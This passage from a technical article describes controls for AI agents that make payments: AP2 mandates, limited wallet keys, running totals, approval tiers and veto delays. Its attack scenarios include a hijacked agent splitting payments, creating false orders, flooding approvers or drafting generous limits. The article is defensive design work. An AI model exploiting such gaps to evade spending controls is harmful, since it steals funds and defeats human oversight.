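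AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* notes that such a grant moves human judgment from each action to the moment of signing. AWS therefore recommends tying each grant to a specific command, parameter pattern or resource, and advises against "wildcard" grants that allow every future operation of a given type. Riskier grants, if the company allows them at all, should require reconfirmation on a schedule.

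### Mandates in the Agent Payments Protocol

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google created for purchases by AI agents, is a detailed public specification of this idea. According to AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, there is currently no feasible way to prevent hidden instructions from hijacking an agent, so the protocol treats every agent as a potential attacker.

AP2 uses a checkout mandate, which covers what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate, which covers how it may pay. Each can be open, meaning it contains only constraints, or closed, meaning it fixes one exact transaction. When the user is absent, a purchase goes as follows.

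1. The agent drafts open mandates for the task.
2. A "trusted surface", a screen that no language model controls, displays them. The user authenticates and approves.
3. The trusted surface signs the open mandates, which include the agent's public key.
4. Later, the agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs its contents and price.
5. The agent signs closed mandates containing a hash of the merchant's signed cart and a hash of the matching open mandate.
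6. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, checks the payment mandates and issues a payment token. The merchant checks the checkout mandates against the cart.
7. The merchant and its payment processor return signed receipts.

The agent writes the first draft, so a hijacked agent can ask for generous limits. The user has to notice this in step 2.

An agent that buys printer supplies might have a payment mandate with these constraints.

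| Constraint | Example | What the verifier checks |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed payees | Two named shops | The payee is on the list |
| Amount range | Up to $200 | This payment is within the range |
| Recurrence | Weekly, at most 12 times | Enough time has passed, and uses remain |
| Budget | $1,000 | Earlier payments plus this one stay within the total |
| Execution date | October to December | The payment date falls in the period |
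| Reference | Hash of the open checkout mandate | The payment belongs to a permitted purchase |

A verifier must refuse a constraint it doesn't recognize. The merchant can also send the purchase back for the user's direct approval.

AP2 defines the amount range in cents, but one of its examples has a maximum of 100.50, and the definition of the budget gives no unit. If one program writes dollars and another reads cents, the limit is wrong by a factor of 100, so a company should test payments just above and just below each limit.

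AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* also forbids an agent to present a mandate again until it has a receipt rejecting the previous attempt. Verifiers may, but need not, reject overlapping uses, so the defense depends partly on the agent, which the protocol is designed not to trust. AP2 suggests having ordinary code control the agent's key and check each closed mandate before signing it.

AP2 recommends giving each mandate the shortest expiry that lets the agent finish its task, and giving users a way to manage active mandates. It assigns this management to the shopping agent and doesn't cover management through an outside trusted surface. A company should keep its own revocation list at the enforcement point, where a hijacked agent can't interfere with a cancellation.

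### Versions and adoption

Version 0.2 of AP2 added purchases made while the user is absent. It is still a pre-release version, according to The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance*. In April 2026, the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, received AP2 and Verifiable Intent, a related framework from Mastercard and Google. A working group chaired by members from Mastercard and Visa will develop both, according to Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (2026). The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a common format for shopping through agents, offers AP2 mandates as an optional extension in its August 2026 version. The extension is active only if both the business and the platform declare support.

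Live use is at an early stage. The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments* describes an agent that bought a cup of coffee under Verifiable Intent, and a pilot in Singapore where a business set what its agent could buy and how much it could spend. American Express published its own framework on 13 October 2026 but had no live integrations, according to ABC Money's *Amex sets out how AI shopping agents should prove what customers asked* (2026). EMVCo, which manages technical specifications for card payments, is developing a way for card companies to look up what a consumer authorized, according to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026).

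There are several competing designs, and AP2's support for bank transfers is still planned. A company that pays suppliers by transfer would therefore do better to copy the structure of AP2's mandates than to wait for its bank to accept them.

### A limited key for an agent's wallet

Algithami contrasts an ordinary blockchain key, which gives its holder full control, with a revocable permission. Programmable wallets under the Ethereum standard ERC-4337 come closer to such a permission because the wallet's own code determines which signatures are accepted. An owner can then give the agent a session key, a second key with limited powers.

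1. The agent creates a key pair and gives the owner the public key.
2. The owner uses the main key to register the session key in the wallet, with its permitted recipients, amounts and expiry.
3. The agent signs a payment with the session key.
4. The wallet's code checks the signature and the rules, updates the total, and pays or refuses.
5. To revoke the key, the owner sends a transaction that deletes it from the wallet.

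Someone who steals the session key can do only what its rules allow, but nobody can reverse payments made before revoking the key takes effect. ERC-4337 also leaves the rules to each wallet's code, and gaps are easy to miss. For example, many digital currencies have an "approve" function that lets another address withdraw money later. A wallet that counts only direct transfers toward the daily limit would let an agent give away far more than that limit through "approve".

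Card companies can do something similar. Under the American Express framework, the agent uses a credential in place of the card number, and the purchase the customer approved sets the credential's scope, according to The Paypers' *American Express publishes Intent Intelligence framework*.

### Split payments and running totals

With a cap of $1,000 per payment and no other limit, a hijacked agent can move $500,000 in 500 payments without prompting anyone for approval. The HSM cluster described earlier could sign them all in about a sixth of a second.

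A daily limit of $20,000 stops this after twenty full-size payments. The limit is in effect the amount the company is prepared to lose before someone checks. If nobody checks, the agent can still move $500,000 in 25 days. One extra $900 payment each working day would stay far below the limit and cost about $225,000 a year, so the company also needs to compare payments with deliveries.

The total should cover the previous 24 hours, not a calendar day. If it resets at midnight, an agent can spend $20,000 at 11:59 p.m. and another $20,000 two minutes later. As with one-time numbers, the enforcement point should update the total before it pays, so that two simultaneous payments can't both use the same remaining allowance.

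### Several agents and one budget

Five agents with separate daily limits of $20,000 can together spend $100,000 a day. AP2 counts a budget per mandate, so five mandates have the same effect. To enforce a common limit, a single counter has to track spending by all five agents. One faulty agent could then use up the day's budget and leave the others unable to pay, so each agent also needs a smaller limit of its own.

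Agents that hand tasks to other agents make this harder, and AP2's current version doesn't cover such delegation. *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) proposes a signed token that names the person, the scope, the permitted tools and the maximum number of hand-offs, with a signed entry added at each hand-off. Dalugoda, who works for a company that develops the protocol, acknowledges that HDP records the scope but leaves enforcement to other software. The first version signs every entry with the issuer's key, so the signatures can't prove which agent made each entry. HDP also has no revocation list, and a token lasts 24 hours by default, which is long enough for a hijacked agent to do a lot of damage.

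### New payees and vague purposes

A limit on amounts alone lets the agent pay anyone. If the mandate lists permitted accounts, an attacker has to control one of them to receive any money. Like the approval record, the list must include account numbers, not just names.

Vague purposes also fail, because software can't check them. It can check whether a chair costs less than $300 and comes from one of two shops, but not whether it's a good chair. American Express plans to cover some purchases that result from an agent's mistake, but warns that claims may be unavailable when the customer's intent was subjective, and gives "best" and "really nice" as examples. A company should turn "buy office supplies at reasonable prices" into a list of shops, product codes and maximum prices. If it can't, a person should approve each purchase.

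### Changing the limits

Whoever can change a limit can do everything the new limit would allow. If one manager can raise the cap from $1,000 to $500,000, that manager can bypass the rule that two people must approve a $500,000 payment. A change therefore needs stronger approval than any action it would permit. This includes less obvious changes, such as adding a payee, extending an expiry, replacing an approver's key or updating the code that checks the rules.

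Lowering a limit should be easy enough that one person can cut the agent's budget to zero at night, although an attacker could use the same power to stop payments.

### Delayed execution with a right of veto

A delay gives people time to catch a bad change after someone has approved it. The enforcement point accepts the request, notifies everyone who can veto it, and waits. If nobody objects before the deadline, it carries out the action.

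| Action | Does a delay help? |
|---|---|
| Add a payee or raise a limit | Yes, since waiting a day rarely costs much |
| Delete a database | Yes, if the company first blocks access and erases the data weeks later |
| Pay a large invoice | Yes, if it isn't due yet |
| Make 10,000 routine payments | No, because nobody can read 10,000 notices |
| Accept a price that lasts one minute | No, because the offer expires |
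| Block an intruder or install an urgent security fix | No, because the attacker keeps working during the wait |

A veto is also useless once the harm has happened. Nobody can recall a confidential file after the recipient has copied it, so any delay has to come before the agent sends it.

With a veto, silence counts as consent, so an attacker at this stage only has to keep people from noticing, rather than obtain a signature. Suppose five officers each have an independent 60% chance of reading a notice in time. The chance that at least one reads it is 99%, but if every notice goes by email, an attacker who blocks the mail server reduces that to zero. The notices should therefore go out over two separate channels. The deadline should also count working days, because a 24-hour delay that starts on Friday evening ends before most people return to work.

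An escrow avoids relying on silence. In *Quantifying Trust*, Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026) propose a standard in which a third party holds an agent's service fee and releases it only after someone has verified the work. This is not enough when the agent needs the customer's money before anyone can judge the result, as in trading, so for those tasks they propose that an insurer take on the risk for a premium. They tested the scheme only in simulation.

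### A design for 10,000 payments a day

Suppose an online marketplace uses an agent to pay thousands of sellers and suppliers. The volumes, limits and times below are illustrative.

The bank-signing key is in an HSM that runs the company's own rule-checking code. The code keeps the running totals, verifies the approvers' hardware signatures on each action digest, and assigns every payment to a tier.

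| Tier | Payments and changes it covers |
|---|---|
| Routine | Up to $1,000 to a listed account, for an unpaid order, with at most $2,000 a day to that payee and $500,000 a day in total |
| One approver | Other payments to listed accounts, up to $50,000 per payee in any 30 days |
| Two of four approvers | Anything larger, including the $500,000 payment, and every new payee |
| Three of five officers | Changes to the limits, the list of approvers or the code |
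| Offline recovery key | Replacement of the officers' keys |

AWS advises against letting a language model that reads untrusted content decide how risky a request is, because instructions hidden in that content could cause it to mark a payment as safe. In this design, a model can send a routine payment to an approver but can't move any payment to a lower tier.

The 30-day total in the second tier prevents another kind of splitting, in which the agent turns a $500,000 payment into ten payments of $50,000 that each need only one approver.

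The design is less strict than AWS's baseline, which calls for human approval of all financial transactions. It uses about 5.4 person-hours a day, compared with the 83 needed to review every payment.

| Tier | Volume | Expected delay | Human time per working day | What an attacker must control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 9,950 a day | Under a second | 60 minutes, to check 20 payments afterward | The agent, a listed payee and the order records |
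| One approver | 48 a day | 30 minutes in working hours | 144 minutes | One approver's device and PIN, or the approver's screen, and a listed payee |
| Two approvers | 2 payments and 5 new payees a day | Up to 4 hours, plus one working day for new payees | 110 minutes | Two approvers, or something they share |
| Three officers | One change a month | One day, plus two working days for vetoes | 4 minutes | Three officers, while the others fail to object |
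| Recovery key | Two sessions a year | Two days | 3 minutes | Two of three key custodians and the locked room |

The times assume three minutes for each unusual payment, 15 minutes per approver for each large payment and five minutes for each new payee. Each officer spends half an hour on each change, and each recovery session takes 6.25 person-hours, as in the earlier example.

The daily sample is the weakest check. If 1% of routine payments were fraudulent, a random sample of 20 would have only an 18% chance of including a fraudulent one. Software should therefore compare every payment with delivery records, and the sample should serve to find faults in those records.

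### A hijacked agent

Suppose an attacker hides instructions in an invoice and takes over the agent. A payment to the attacker's own account fails because the account isn't listed, and adding it takes two approvers and a day's notice.

The attacker may already be a listed seller. If the agent can also create false orders, it can send that seller $2,000 a day. If the company compares payments with deliveries every five days, it loses up to $10,000 per dishonest seller. With enough dishonest sellers, the total loss could reach $500,000 a day. The order records therefore have to come from a system the agent can't write to.

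The agent can also flood the approvers with requests. The enforcement point should cap unusual requests at, say, 100 a day and suspend the agent if it exceeds the cap. Genuine payments would then be delayed, but no money would be lost.

### A compromised approval interface

If an attacker alters the approval page, as happened at Bybit, money in the one-approver tier can still go only to a listed account. The loss is therefore at most $50,000 in 30 days for each listed payee the attacker controls.

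For a $500,000 payment, the two approvers should use software from different suppliers, and each program should decode the record independently. The attacker can then deceive one approver but can't get the second signature. If both programs load the payment details from the same compromised server, the attacker can deceive both approvers.

As a further defense, the HSM sends notices of any accepted change to the limits through a separate system, so officers who signed the wrong change have two working days to see what it really does before it takes effect. A similar delay on the change to Bybit's wallet might have saved the money if someone had read the notice on software that the attackers didn't control.

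### An absent approver

If each approver has a 90% chance of answering in time, at least two will answer 99.6% of the time when there are four approvers, compared with 97.2% when there are three. The fourth approver also gives attackers another target. If an attacker has a 2% chance of controlling each person, and the approvers share no weakness, the chance of controlling at least two rises from 0.12% with three approvers to 0.23% with four.

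An unusual payment goes first to the approver on duty, then to a deputy if the approver hasn't answered within an hour. If nobody answers within four hours, the enforcement point holds the payment, which matches AWS's advice to block by default. An approver going on holiday should not lend a colleague their key and PIN. The company has to arrange a temporary replacement several days ahead, because three officers must approve it.

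### A lost key

When an approver loses a security key, an administrator immediately removes its public key from the list, and the other three approvers can still approve payments. Adding a replacement key requires the officers' approval and the two-day delay, because the request might come from a thief. If an HSM fails, another module in the cluster takes over.

If the officers lose three of their five keys, too few remain to approve any change, so the custodians use the offline recovery key to sign a new list of officers. If the recovery key is lost and its backup fails, the officers can register a new one. That change should take at least a week, and the custodians should be able to veto it with the current recovery key. Otherwise, an attacker with three officers' keys could replace the recovery key and lock the company out.

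### Emergency access and its abuse

The company needs one emergency power to stop payments and another to make them. Any approver or officer can suspend the agent at once, but restarting it takes two approvers. A disgruntled approver could halt 10,000 payments a day, so the company should log every suspension and let an administrator remove that person's key.

Emergency payments need tighter control. Suppose the approval app fails on the day a critical supplier must be paid. The company keeps two spare security keys in sealed bags in separate safes, held by different people. Used together, the keys can approve up to $50,000 in total, only to listed accounts, for 24 hours after first use. They can't add payees or change limits. Each use alerts all five officers by phone, and someone outside the finance department reviews the payments the next working day. The company then replaces both keys.

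An attacker may cause an emergency so that the weaker procedure applies, for instance by disabling the approval app and then calling the finance team in the voice of an executive to demand an urgent payment. The $50,000 total limits how much the attacker can steal. A larger emergency allowance would be more convenient in a real crisis, but it would also give attackers more reason to cause one. If staff open the safes for the emergency keys every month, the normal approval process is too slow, and people will start to treat those keys as the ordinary way to pay.
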